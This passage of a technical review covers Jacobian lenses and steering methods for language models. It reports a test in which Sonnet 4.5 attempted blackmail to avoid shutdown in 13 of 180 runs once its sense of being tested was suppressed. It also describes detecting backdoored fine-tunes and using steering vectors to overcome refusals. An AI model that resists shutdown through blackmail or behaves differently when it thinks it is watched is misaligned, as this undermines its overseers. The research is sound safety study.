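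Removing the ten most active token vectors at every position also affected tasks unevenly. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the removal covered enough layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, Gurnee and colleagues kept the vectors for any tokens that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next words.

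The lens was informative only from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Near the end, it mostly showed the next token. In the first third, its readouts were noisy and the token vectors lay close to a low-dimensional linear subspace. This resembles the steep early layers that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama, though the two studies used different averages. In later layers, the token vectors spanned most of the residual stream.

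Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. A test that didn't use the lens suggests that something changes at 38%. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% onwards, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other, like the jumps between stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found.

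Within the band, the next layer's MLP also produces an output up to about ten times larger for a token vector than for a random vector of the same length. For the directions in which the previous layer's neurons write, the output was about as large as for a random vector. This test fed each vector to the MLP alone, without the rest of an activation, so the ratios may differ in ordinary text.

### Which directions survive averaging

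In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (October 2026) work out which directions an averaged Jacobian favours. Let K be the Jacobian for one text, one starting position and one lag, which is the number of tokens between the changed position and the affected one. The effect of a unit vector v is then Kv, and three quantities describe it:

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of Kv over all texts and lags.
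- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the share of this length that remains after averaging Kv over lags within each text. It is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position, and lower if effects at different positions partly cancel.
- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the share of the remaining length that survives averaging over texts.

Multiplying them gives the length of the averaged effect:

|J̄v| = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

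The largest singular value of J̄ is the maximum of this product over all unit vectors. Each later singular value is the maximum over directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier values. The table gives three made-up directions, each moving the final activation along a single line.

| Effect of the direction | Text 1, next two tokens | Text 2, next two tokens | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
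|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Varies between tokens | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Varies between texts | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second direction has the largest effect on average, but its weight in the lens is only half that of the first. The lengths in the formula are ordinary distances between final activations, and a different measure of output change would select other directions.

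The formula is true by definition, but it explains some of the lens's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of copying. A topic that the model represents throughout a sentence should have a steady effect, while the part of speech of the next word changes from token to token, so its effects are more likely to cancel.

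Ostrow and colleagues tested the lens's 50 strongest directions on new text in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found them consistently more coherent than random directions. PCA directions had surprisingly large magnitudes, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens's directions from about the fifth onwards. So some of the directions along which activations vary most also have large effects, though averaging may hide part of them.

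They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they controlled how long each hidden state persisted and how quickly it rotated. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in nearly every run. A modified lens, which weights the lags with a wave of a chosen frequency, picked out the states that rotated at that frequency. The modified lens might help find fast-changing information such as syntax, but they tested it only on the artificial sequences.

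### Average and individual spectra

Neither coherence in the product formula exceeds 1, so |J̄v| is at most a(v). A direction with a large singular value in J̄ therefore has at least as large an effect on average over individual texts. But a direction can have a large effect in every text and still lie in the near-null space of J̄ if its effects cancel in the average.

This is why the average need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, as the spectra of the four open models showed. The texts in that comparison ranged from Wikipedia articles in six languages to computer code, contracts and recipes. The effective rank of J̄ mainly describes the directions that such varied texts share.

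The same theory explains how the lens can find important directions that hold little variance. Suppose the Jacobian for each text and lag multiplies h₁ by s and h₂ by either s or −s, with the sign varying so that the average for h₂ is zero. Only the h₁ term remains after averaging, so every nonzero token vector points along h₁. If h₁ has variance β and h₂ has variance 1, then h₁ holds β/(1 + β) of the variance, which is 10% for β = 1/9 and 90% for β = 9. The Jacobians are the same in both cases, so the singular values of J̄ don't limit the share of variance that its leading directions explain. The theory is therefore compatible with the 10% that Gurnee and colleagues measured, and with any other share.

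The J-space itself consists of combinations of token vectors, not of the singular directions in this theory. The link between them is

token vector = ∑ σᵢ (bᵢ · w) aᵢ

where w is the token's unembedding vector and aᵢ and bᵢ are the input and output directions of J̄. Each token vector is thus a mixture of input directions. A direction gets a large share if J̄ stretches it strongly and its output points towards the token.

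### An explanation based on Gaussian activations

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the lens differently, as an approximation to the best linear prediction of future final activations. They rely on Stein's lemma. If activations h follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, then for a smooth function F that does not grow too quickly,

average Jacobian of F = Cov(F(h), h) C⁻¹

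The right-hand side is the ordinary least-squares slope. For F(h) = h³ and a standard Gaussian h, the average of the slope 3h² is 3, and the least-squares slope is also 3. But if h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, while the least-squares slope is 1.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. Yan and colleagues accept that this causes errors, which they found grew with distance from the final layer in Qwen3-8B. Their account is therefore most plausible in late layers, where the lens adds least to the logit lens. The coherence theory makes no assumption about how activations are distributed.

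They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. When they averaged only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten at 18% more combinations of layer and position. Averaging only the top 1% made the lens worse than the original.

### Long distances and repeated layers

Cancellation should get worse with distance, since texts can diverge more over more layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, and in two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Across 39 layers of the Qwen model, the root-mean-square singular value of the average Jacobian fell to 0.46, compared with 1 for the identity matrix. The top token after multiplying activations by this matrix matched the model's final prediction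 only 2% of the time.

Specific concepts could still be recovered after the same 39 layers, such as "Italy" on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Wang and Reid conclude that averaging preserves the response in a few meaningful directions on which texts agree and cancels it in most others. Overall measures of how well J̄ predicts the final activation can therefore make the lens look useless even when it works for particular concepts.

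Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Within one run, the average Jacobian carried "Italy" to the end. It did not carry "Italy" from one run to the next, although the activation as a whole matched its target better there than in the Qwen model. Ouro's training requires that the output layer can decode the stream after every run. Wang and Reid think each run therefore turns its results into a form close to output tokens, which the next run re-encodes nonlinearly.

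A lens aimed at Ouro's final activation showed only punctuation during the first three runs, but lenses aimed at the end of each run showed meaningful content from the second run onwards. In Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers, content persisted through all 16 repetitions, but a lens worked only about two repetitions ahead. Unreadable lens output is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains nothing meaningful, which may also apply to the early layers of Sonnet 4.5.

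### Training autoencoders on high-gain directions

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the singular directions of J̄ to prepare activations for sparse autoencoders. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 1,536 "live" directions, which have the largest singular values, and removed the other 768 "quiet" directions. They expected the live directions to carry more of the meaning.

Before training any autoencoder, they tested this with simple classifiers that could use only a few coordinates of the activation. On 36 tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the sentiment of a review, the classifiers were more accurate on the live part than on the full activation at both layers they tested. On a broader set of 113 tasks, using the live part made little difference. Most of the advantage disappeared once they trained autoencoders on the live part. An autoencoder with their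 new design did about as well on full activations in most settings.

Removing the quiet directions increased the model's loss, so they are not a null space. The model scored 95% when they were removed at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, on a scale where 0% is its loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is its normal loss. Adding the original quiet part back to the autoencoder's output raised the score to 99%. Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with little average effect may still matter in specific contexts, as expected from the product formula.

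### Variants and later tests

Gurnee and colleagues tried several changes to the method, including freezing the attention weights, counting effects only on the current position, and taking medians instead of means. None changed the results much. A more serious limitation is that the lens can identify only single-token concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of photosynthesis, the lens could show only the fragment "phot".

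They therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they took many short passages and averaged the activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for other words and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance. Stein's lemma suggests this should approximate a token vector. The template lens recovered long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

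Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices using weights chosen so that the lens reveals known intermediate concepts on a set of training questions. The weights can be negative. The J++-lens also changes the backward pass to reduce noise.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested both lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B that they had fine-tuned to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They extracted the main directions in which the fine-tuned weights differed from the originals and translated these directions into tokens. Within layers, the Jacobian lens ranked words for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking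 for all layers combined, because it also promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings and placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11. Both lenses gave mixed results when applied to differences in activations instead of weights.

The lens has also had mixed success in detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the vectors for such words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

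*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict this awareness in a model trained for the purpose. It measured success by the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The original readout had a median of 0.531 on four benchmarks, and a longer list of words to look for raised this to 0.717. The choice of words may therefore explain much of the original readout's weakness, but even the longer list stayed near chance on one benchmark.

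## Measuring an intervention by its effect on the predicted distribution

The Jacobian lens ranks directions by how far they move the final activation, averaged over many texts. One could instead rank them by how much they change the logits or the probabilities of the next token. A network can have a different sensitive subspace under each measure.

Suppose a model predicts tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The table shows the effects of changing the activation at an earlier layer along each of four perpendicular directions. The resulting changes in the final activation are also perpendicular to each other. The last column is the standard deviation of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

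| Direction | Distance the final activation moves | Changes in logits A, B, C | Length of logit change | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05, −0.05, 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Direction 1 has the largest effect measured by distance, direction 2 by the change in logits, and direction 4 by the change in probabilities. Direction 2 doesn't affect the prediction because it changes every logit by the same amount, and softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. The rank of the Jacobian also changes, from 4 for the final activation to 3 for the logits and 2 for the probabilities.

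In a real language model, the exact rank would hardly change, because the unembedding usually maps only the zero vector to zero, but the effective rank can change a great deal.

This problem arose twice in an unfinished analysis of a single model, Gemma-4-31B, posted on a forum in 2026. Gemma's final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and some factors are about 30 times smaller than others. When the analysis measured distance before this step, a few coordinates accounted for nearly all the effect of earlier layers, but steering along the directions that moved those coordinates most barely changed the output.

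The same coordinates distorted a comparison of averaged Jacobians between layers. Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has early, middle and late blocks of similar layers. Including the learned factors, or leaving out just eight coordinates, restored this pattern.

Measuring the logits was still misleading in early layers. The strongest directions there slightly raised the logits of a huge number of tokens, including many that never appeared in the sample of text. The analysis concludes that this made the early layers look alike, and that the similarity is spurious when tokens are weighted by their probability. Its author suspects that the similarity within Claude's early block is also spurious, but could not check. If it is, the test with mixtures of two countries would still support a boundary at 38% of Sonnet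 4.5's depth.

### From probabilities to a matrix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution p′ is from the original p. It is the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from p. If an intervention adds dᵥ to the logit of each token v, the new probabilities are proportional to pᵥ exp(dᵥ), and the divergence is exactly

KL = log ∑ pᵥ exp(dᵥ) − ∑ pᵥdᵥ

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) builds its account of steering at the final layer on an equivalent formula. For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of the dᵥ plus half their variance. The means cancel, which leaves

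KL ≈ ½ Var(d)

where the variance weights each token by its current probability. This is half the square of the last column in the table.

A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector wᵥ with the final normalised activation. If J is the Jacobian from an earlier activation to that final activation, adding δ changes the logit by wᵥ·Jδ. The variance of these changes is (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ), where H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. Therefore

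KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace for this measure. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values of H^(1/2)J, so every formula for effective rank still applies.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation with deliberately small steps in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

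For larger steps, the approximation can be too high or too low. If a token has probability 0.5 and its logit rises by 5, the approximation gives 3.1 but the true divergence is 1.8. If the token's probability is 0.01, the same rise gives an approximation of 0.12 but the true divergence is 0.86. G can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a strong push towards an unlikely token, which is often the purpose of steering.

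In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested the measure on changes of wording. They wrote 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by replacing one token, and measured how predictions differed between prompts in Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen, the ordinary distance between two prompts' input vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the divergence between their predictions. The correlation was 0.84 for a distance that added up the effects measured by G along the straight line between the prompts. Following the line can help because a direction in the null space of G at one point may not be in the null space further along.

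Cavanagh and colleagues also tried the ordinary distance and the angle between lists of probabilities. The measure based on G did best in all but one comparison, partly because they judged all three measures by KL divergence, which G is designed to approximate.

### Confident predictions and later tokens

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, their unembedding vectors differ from the mean by (1 − p)(w_A − w_B) and −p(w_A − w_B). The covariance is then

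H = p(1 − p)(w_A − w_B)(w_A − w_B)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so G has rank at most one, even if J has full rank. To second order, only movement along Jᵀ(w_A − w_B) changes the prediction. The effect also shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

If k tokens have nonzero probability, the rank of H is at most k − 1. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so in a real model H usually has full rank, and a confident prediction creates a near-null space. For example, suppose ten tokens have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length one. If they are equally likely, H has nine eigenvalues of 0.1. If one token has probability 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, H has one eigenvalue of 0.091 and eight of 0.01.

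Picozzi tested ways to predict the effective dimension of H, defined as ∑ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H and those well below α add little to the sum. In 14 models from seven families, the probabilities alone predicted the effective dimension better than a formula that also used the unembedding vectors, but that formula better predicted how quickly the eigenvalues fell.

A ten-token message in GPT-2 Small has 7,680 input coordinates, but the next prediction depends on a single 768-dimensional final activation. At least 6,912 dimensions of the message therefore have no first-order effect on that prediction. They can still affect predictions at later positions, because those positions also attend to the message.

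Gurnee and colleagues found such delayed effects when they added a token vector throughout a user's message and asked the model to name any thought it detected. After they added the vector for "lightning", the model said the word at the right point in its answer and not before. They also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best passed token vectors between positions. On ordinary text, this changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, but the rate at which the model reported implanted concepts fell from 54% to 9%. A G computed for one next token would miss most of these heads' importance.

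### The effective rank of G

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published FishBack, a steering method that uses G at intermediate layers. They measured the effective rank of G using the entropy of its eigenvalues, and the table gives medians over individual contexts.

| Model | Layers | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 18, 29, 117, 131 | 2.4%, 3.7%, 15.2%, 17.1% |
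| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 4.3, 5.6, 4.5 | 0.10%, 0.14%, 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18, 27 | 3.2, 4.5, 6.1 | 0.08%, 0.11%, 0.15% |

The GPT-2 figures come from the full matrix G. For the 8B models, the full matrix required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximated it within 50 dimensions and kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens. The 8B results therefore could not exceed 50, and two of the GPT-2 values are above that limit.

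They take the low figures as evidence that 50 dimensions capture nearly all of G, but the calculation doesn't measure the rest. If the other 4,046 dimensions held 10% of the total, spread evenly, the effective rank at Llama's layer 8 would be about 12 instead of 4.3, which is still very low for a stream of 4,096 coordinates.

The choice of texts also favours low values. Wang and colleagues used only contexts in which the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from their test set and together had a probability of at least 70%. If three tokens had all the probability, the rank of G could not exceed 2 at any layer.

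This selection does not explain the whole pattern. In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank falls from 131 at layer 11 to 18 at layer 3. H should be the same at both layers because both use the same contexts, so the Jacobians must cause the fall. In Llama, the effective rank barely changes between layers, so the concentrated predictions may explain more of the result there.

Using G also leaves the units of the activation arbitrary. Picozzi points out that any invertible change of coordinates, not just a rotation, leaves the model's behaviour the same if the later weights change to match. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.06. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and compensate in the next layer, both entries become 1 and the effective rank becomes 2. The exact rank and the predicted divergence for any given intervention stay the same.

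### The smallest disturbance for a required change

To steer with G, FishBack first defines a concept score, the dot product of the final activation and a fixed vector β. For the past tense, β is the average difference between tokens such as "ran" and "run". At the earlier layer, the score rises fastest along q = Jᵀβ, and a displacement δ changes it by q·δ to first order.

The method looks for the δ that changes the score by a required amount ρ with the least disturbance to the prediction. It minimises ½δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ. With a Lagrange multiplier ν, the condition for a minimum is

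Gδ = νq

If q has no component in the null space of G, the shortest solution is

δ = ρ G⁺q / (q·G⁺q)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. Adding a vector from the null space of G would not change the estimated disturbance, but the estimate says nothing about effects beyond second order. The formula leaves such vectors out because they only make the intervention longer.

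If G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, steering along q adds (0.5, 0.5), with an estimated divergence of 12.6. The formula instead adds approximately (0.01, 0.99), with an estimated divergence of 0.5. Both changes reach the same score, but the second is almost entirely in the direction to which the prediction is less sensitive. If q were (1, 0), both methods would choose the same direction, so using G would not lower the divergence.

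The displacement from the formula is 40% longer than the one along q, which matters because G describes only small changes. The formula is designed to go further along weakly sensitive directions, where a boundary between stable regions could make the real effect much larger than the estimate. To limit this problem, FishBack takes up to 30 steps. It recomputes G at each step in GPT-2 Small, but in the 8B models it keeps the original J and updates only H and q.

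The direction that Wang and colleagues tested also differs from the optimal direction, G⁺q. They first add a multiple of the identity to G to make it invertible. They then keep only the part of the solution perpendicular to q and mix it with q in fixed proportions, so that the result has a cosine of 0.3 with q in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the 8B models. They did this to guarantee progress towards the concept, but in the 8B models the unmodified solution already had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so this step reduced its alignment with q.

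### Comparisons with other steering methods

Wang and colleagues compared FishBack with five methods:

- CAA adds the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts.
- ActAdd uses the difference between a single pair of prompts.
- ITI finds directions by training classifiers on attention heads.
- ReFT learns a change to the activation.
- Representation Surgery fits a linear map plus a constant.

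They also tested an ablated version of FishBack that steers along q alone. Each method had to raise the desired verb form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

They compared the methods at equal success on the concept, measuring the KL divergence among all tokens outside the set of verb forms. The table gives each method's median divergence divided by FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack's was lower. It covers all four GPT-2 layers but only the early and middle layers of the 8B models.

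| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Ablation (q alone) | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The ablation is the best test of G because it changes only G. When both methods reached the target, FishBack disturbed other tokens less than the ablation did in 80% of cases in GPT-2 Small, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. In Qwen, the ablation reached 23% to 36% of targets, depending on the layer, while FishBack reached 68% to 75%.

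The outcome measure covers only a small part of the prediction. Wang and colleagues say that the verb forms have a small share of the probability in their contexts, but their selection rule requires at least 70%. The measured divergence therefore describes changes within the remaining 30% or less. If steering towards the past tense also made the model switch from "walked" to "ran", the measure would not detect it.

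The advantage nearly disappeared three quarters of the way through the 8B models. Only 1 of 18 comparisons remained significant at Llama's layer 24, and 2 of 18 at Qwen's layer 27. In GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant even at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a more even G, for which correcting for unequal sensitivity helps less. This fits Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue fell 40-fold between the early and late layers. It fits Llama less well, because the ratio barely changed between layer 16 (about 4,000) and layer 24 (3,900), yet the number of significant comparisons dropped from 10 to 1. Picozzi also found a larger advantage in early and middle layers than near the output.

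Another experiment used H, the correct matrix for the final layer, in place of G at earlier layers. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen this disturbed other tokens 1.4 to 3.6 times as much as using G, so the Jacobian is a necessary part of the method. The increase was larger in later layers, which is odd because G should approach H near the output, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it.

All the FishBack experiments concern three changes to English verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because, for small steps, the optimal direction never changes the predicted distribution more than steering along q does. But that guarantee does not cover the modified direction they applied or the large changes they sought. Verb endings are also unusually well suited to G because a single next token determines them, whereas honesty or politeness can depend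 on choices spread over a whole answer.

Picozzi's experiments cover a wider range of behaviour, including true statements about capital cities and resistance to flattering the user, though in smaller models. One experiment averaged G over four reference prompts and used the average to compute a single steering vector for many prompts. In four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the vector shifted the average response to unseen prompts in the intended direction in all 24 settings. It also changed the predictions along whole reference passages 3 to 6 times less than steering without G. Those passages continued the same four prompts used to compute the average, so it is less clear how well the vector would preserve behaviour on other text.

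## Steering along sensitive directions and editing within a null space

Steering usually starts with a concept, such as the past tense, and looks for a direction that produces it. It can also start by finding the directions that affect later layers most, then checking what the model writes when pushed along them. Some methods for editing a model's weights instead look for directions that existing inputs leave unused, so that large changes there do not alter what the model already does.

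### Searching for the largest later change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search known as MELBO. It adds a vector of fixed length R at an early layer and uses gradient ascent to find the direction that moves a later layer's activations farthest. If F is the map between the two layers, the simplest version maximises

|F(h + Rv) − F(h)|²

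over all vectors v of length one. The formula does not mention any behaviour, and a single prompt is enough to run the search. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and the search can keep each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. A search of this kind found the original vector from which Jacob G-W derived more than 800 perpendicular coding vectors.

For small R, the change is approximately RJv, so the best v is the input direction with the largest singular value of J. For larger R, the curvature of F also matters, and the search can find directions that have little effect until the push crosses the boundary of a stable region.

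For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner's vectors produced varied, fluent text at an intermediate length, although they had expected that short vectors might do nothing and long ones might produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all. This makes sense if the sensitive subspace is small, because a random direction then has only a small component in it.

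In one experiment, the base model Qwen-1.8B was given an arithmetic problem preceded by an example that stated the answer without any working. The model copied this format and got 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model work step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%.

They also fine-tuned versions of the model to abandon arithmetic for an unrelated outburst when the problem contained certain numbers. They trained 100 vectors on a prompt without the trigger, and one to three of them elicited each planted behaviour. The search failed on a subtler version, in which the trigger made the model multiply instead of add, possibly because the search rewards large changes in activations and switching operations may change them much less than switching topic.

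### Finding the leading directions by power iteration

Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replace MELBO's search with its small-R solution. Their method, Power Steering, finds the k input directions with the largest singular values without computing the whole Jacobian:

1. Choose k random perpendicular vectors of length one at the earlier layer.
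2. For each vector v, compute Jv, the rate at which the later layer's activations change along v.
3. Backpropagate Jv to the earlier layer, which gives JᵀJv.
4. Make the k results perpendicular and of length one again, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of v along the input direction aᵢ by σᵢ². If J has singular values 3 and 1 and v starts with equal components along the two input directions, the ratio of those components is 9 to 1 after one round, 81 to 1 after two and about 59,000 to 1 after five. If the singular values differ by only 10%, the ratio after five rounds is 2.6 to 1. The method converges quickly because the leading singular values are well separated. After the last round, the singular value decomposition of a small matrix with k columns separates the directions within the subspace.

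About five rounds of three passes each are enough, so a pair of layers takes roughly 15 forward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian in a stream of that width. The count of 15 seems to treat the k vectors as one batch, so the amount of arithmetic still grows with k. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the same iteration to steer the image generator Stable Diffusion. It runs five rounds at the first steering step and two at each later step, because each of these starts from the direction found at the previous step.

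The method needs little enough compute that Ayyub and Strand could test every pair of layers in a model. According to an earlier write-up of the method, this took about 30 minutes for one prompt in Qwen3-8B, on eight data-centre GPUs, with 12 vectors per pair. The vector with the largest singular value did not always change the predicted distribution most, which is to be expected because the search measures distances between activations instead of changes in probability. The calculation does not determine the sign of each vector, so a full search has to test both v and −v.

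### How Power Steering compares with other searches

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering, MELBO and CAA, which uses the average difference between contrasting prompts, on seven of Anthropic's question sets about risks from advanced AI. In Qwen3-14B, Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better between question sets. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the logits of the first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged the written answers.

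The earlier write-up tested the same model on two question sets and found that, at high strengths, MELBO and Power Steering often kept the model from giving a clear answer, while CAA never did. That test favoured MELBO and Power Steering, because it produced 12 vectors with each but only one with CAA, and picked the best of the 12 using the evaluation questions. If the larger comparison chose vectors the same way, part of their advantage over CAA would come from having more candidates.

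The write-up also repeated MELBO's arithmetic experiment in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. Its strength had been tuned for the arithmetic problems, which may explain part of the drop.

Mack's follow-up to MELBO, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, approximates the change in the later layer as a sum of terms. Each term is an output direction multiplied by a simple function of the push's component along an input direction. If the function is linear, the solution is the singular value decomposition of J, which recovers the model's own directions only if they are perpendicular.

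For example, suppose a layer responds equally to the input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its two responses are perpendicular. The leading singular vector is proportional to the sum of the two input directions, (1.6, 0.8), and the second to their difference, (0.4, −0.8). Neither singular vector matches either of the directions to which the layer responds separately. Higher derivatives can help to distinguish those two directions.

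Mack tested how well vectors learned from 2 to 16 prompts changed Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's responses to new requests that it would normally refuse. Vectors learned with an exponential function worked best at every sample size, those learned with a quadratic function came next, and the exact singular vectors of J did worst. Singular vectors of a rough approximation to J based on 32 random projections of the output did better than the exact ones.

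The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different models, prompts and scores. Ayyub and Strand found that steering was easiest on prompts where the model was close to the boundary between two behaviours. A small push can decide the behaviour on these prompts, so the Jacobian is more likely to be adequate. When the desired behaviour requires a larger push, the curvature that Power Steering ignores should matter more.

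### Steering as a control problem

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, intervene at every layer and use the Jacobians to plan the interventions together. At each layer, they take the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones, as the concept's direction v. They set a target for v·h, the amount of the concept in the activation h.

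Their planning method, the linear quadratic regulator, comes from control engineering. It assumes that a deviation δ from the target becomes Aδ + u at the next layer, where A is the layer's Jacobian and u is the intervention. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared interventions over all layers.

Suppose a deviation of 1 would grow to 2 at the last layer, and deviations and interventions have equal weight. The best intervention u minimises (2 + u)² + u², so u = −1 and the deviation falls from 2 to 1. If more layers followed and amplified the remainder, a larger intervention would be better. The calculation therefore runs backwards from the last layer and gives more weight to directions that later layers stretch.

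The result is a matrix K for each layer, and the intervention is

u = (target − v·h) Kv

Kv is the same for every input, so the method uses one fixed steering vector per layer, with a strength that depends on how far the current activation is from the target. The Jacobians determine the vector's direction. Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians once, at the average activations of the desired prompts.

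### Jacobian agreement and accumulated error

One set of Jacobians can serve many inputs only if the Jacobians are similar across inputs. To check whether they are, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared their strongest output directions, weighted by singular value. A score of 1 means a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5. They report the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models.

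However, the score does not compare input directions. If one Jacobian responds only to h₁ and another only to h₂, but both write to the same output direction, their score is still 1. The controller also depends on which inputs a layer responds to, so these scores are incomplete evidence that it can reuse the Jacobians.

Errors at one layer also pass through all the later ones. Skifstad and colleagues derive the bound

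|δₖ| ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ |δ₁| + ∑ᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (|εᵢ| + ½Lᵢ|δᵢ|²)

where the sum runs over the layers before k. Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1, so it describes how a deviation travels once the controller is running. The term ½Lᵢ|δᵢ|² limits the error from treating layer i as linear. The εᵢ arise because passing an average activation through a layer does not give exactly the average activation of the next.

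The bound depends strongly on whether the controlled layers shrink deviations. If each layer adds an error of 1 and multiplies earlier errors by 0.8, the total never exceeds 5, but with a factor of 1.1 it reaches about 109 after 26 layers. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated each Lᵢ from the largest error in sampled runs, so an unusual input could still produce an error above the bound.

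### What the controller achieved

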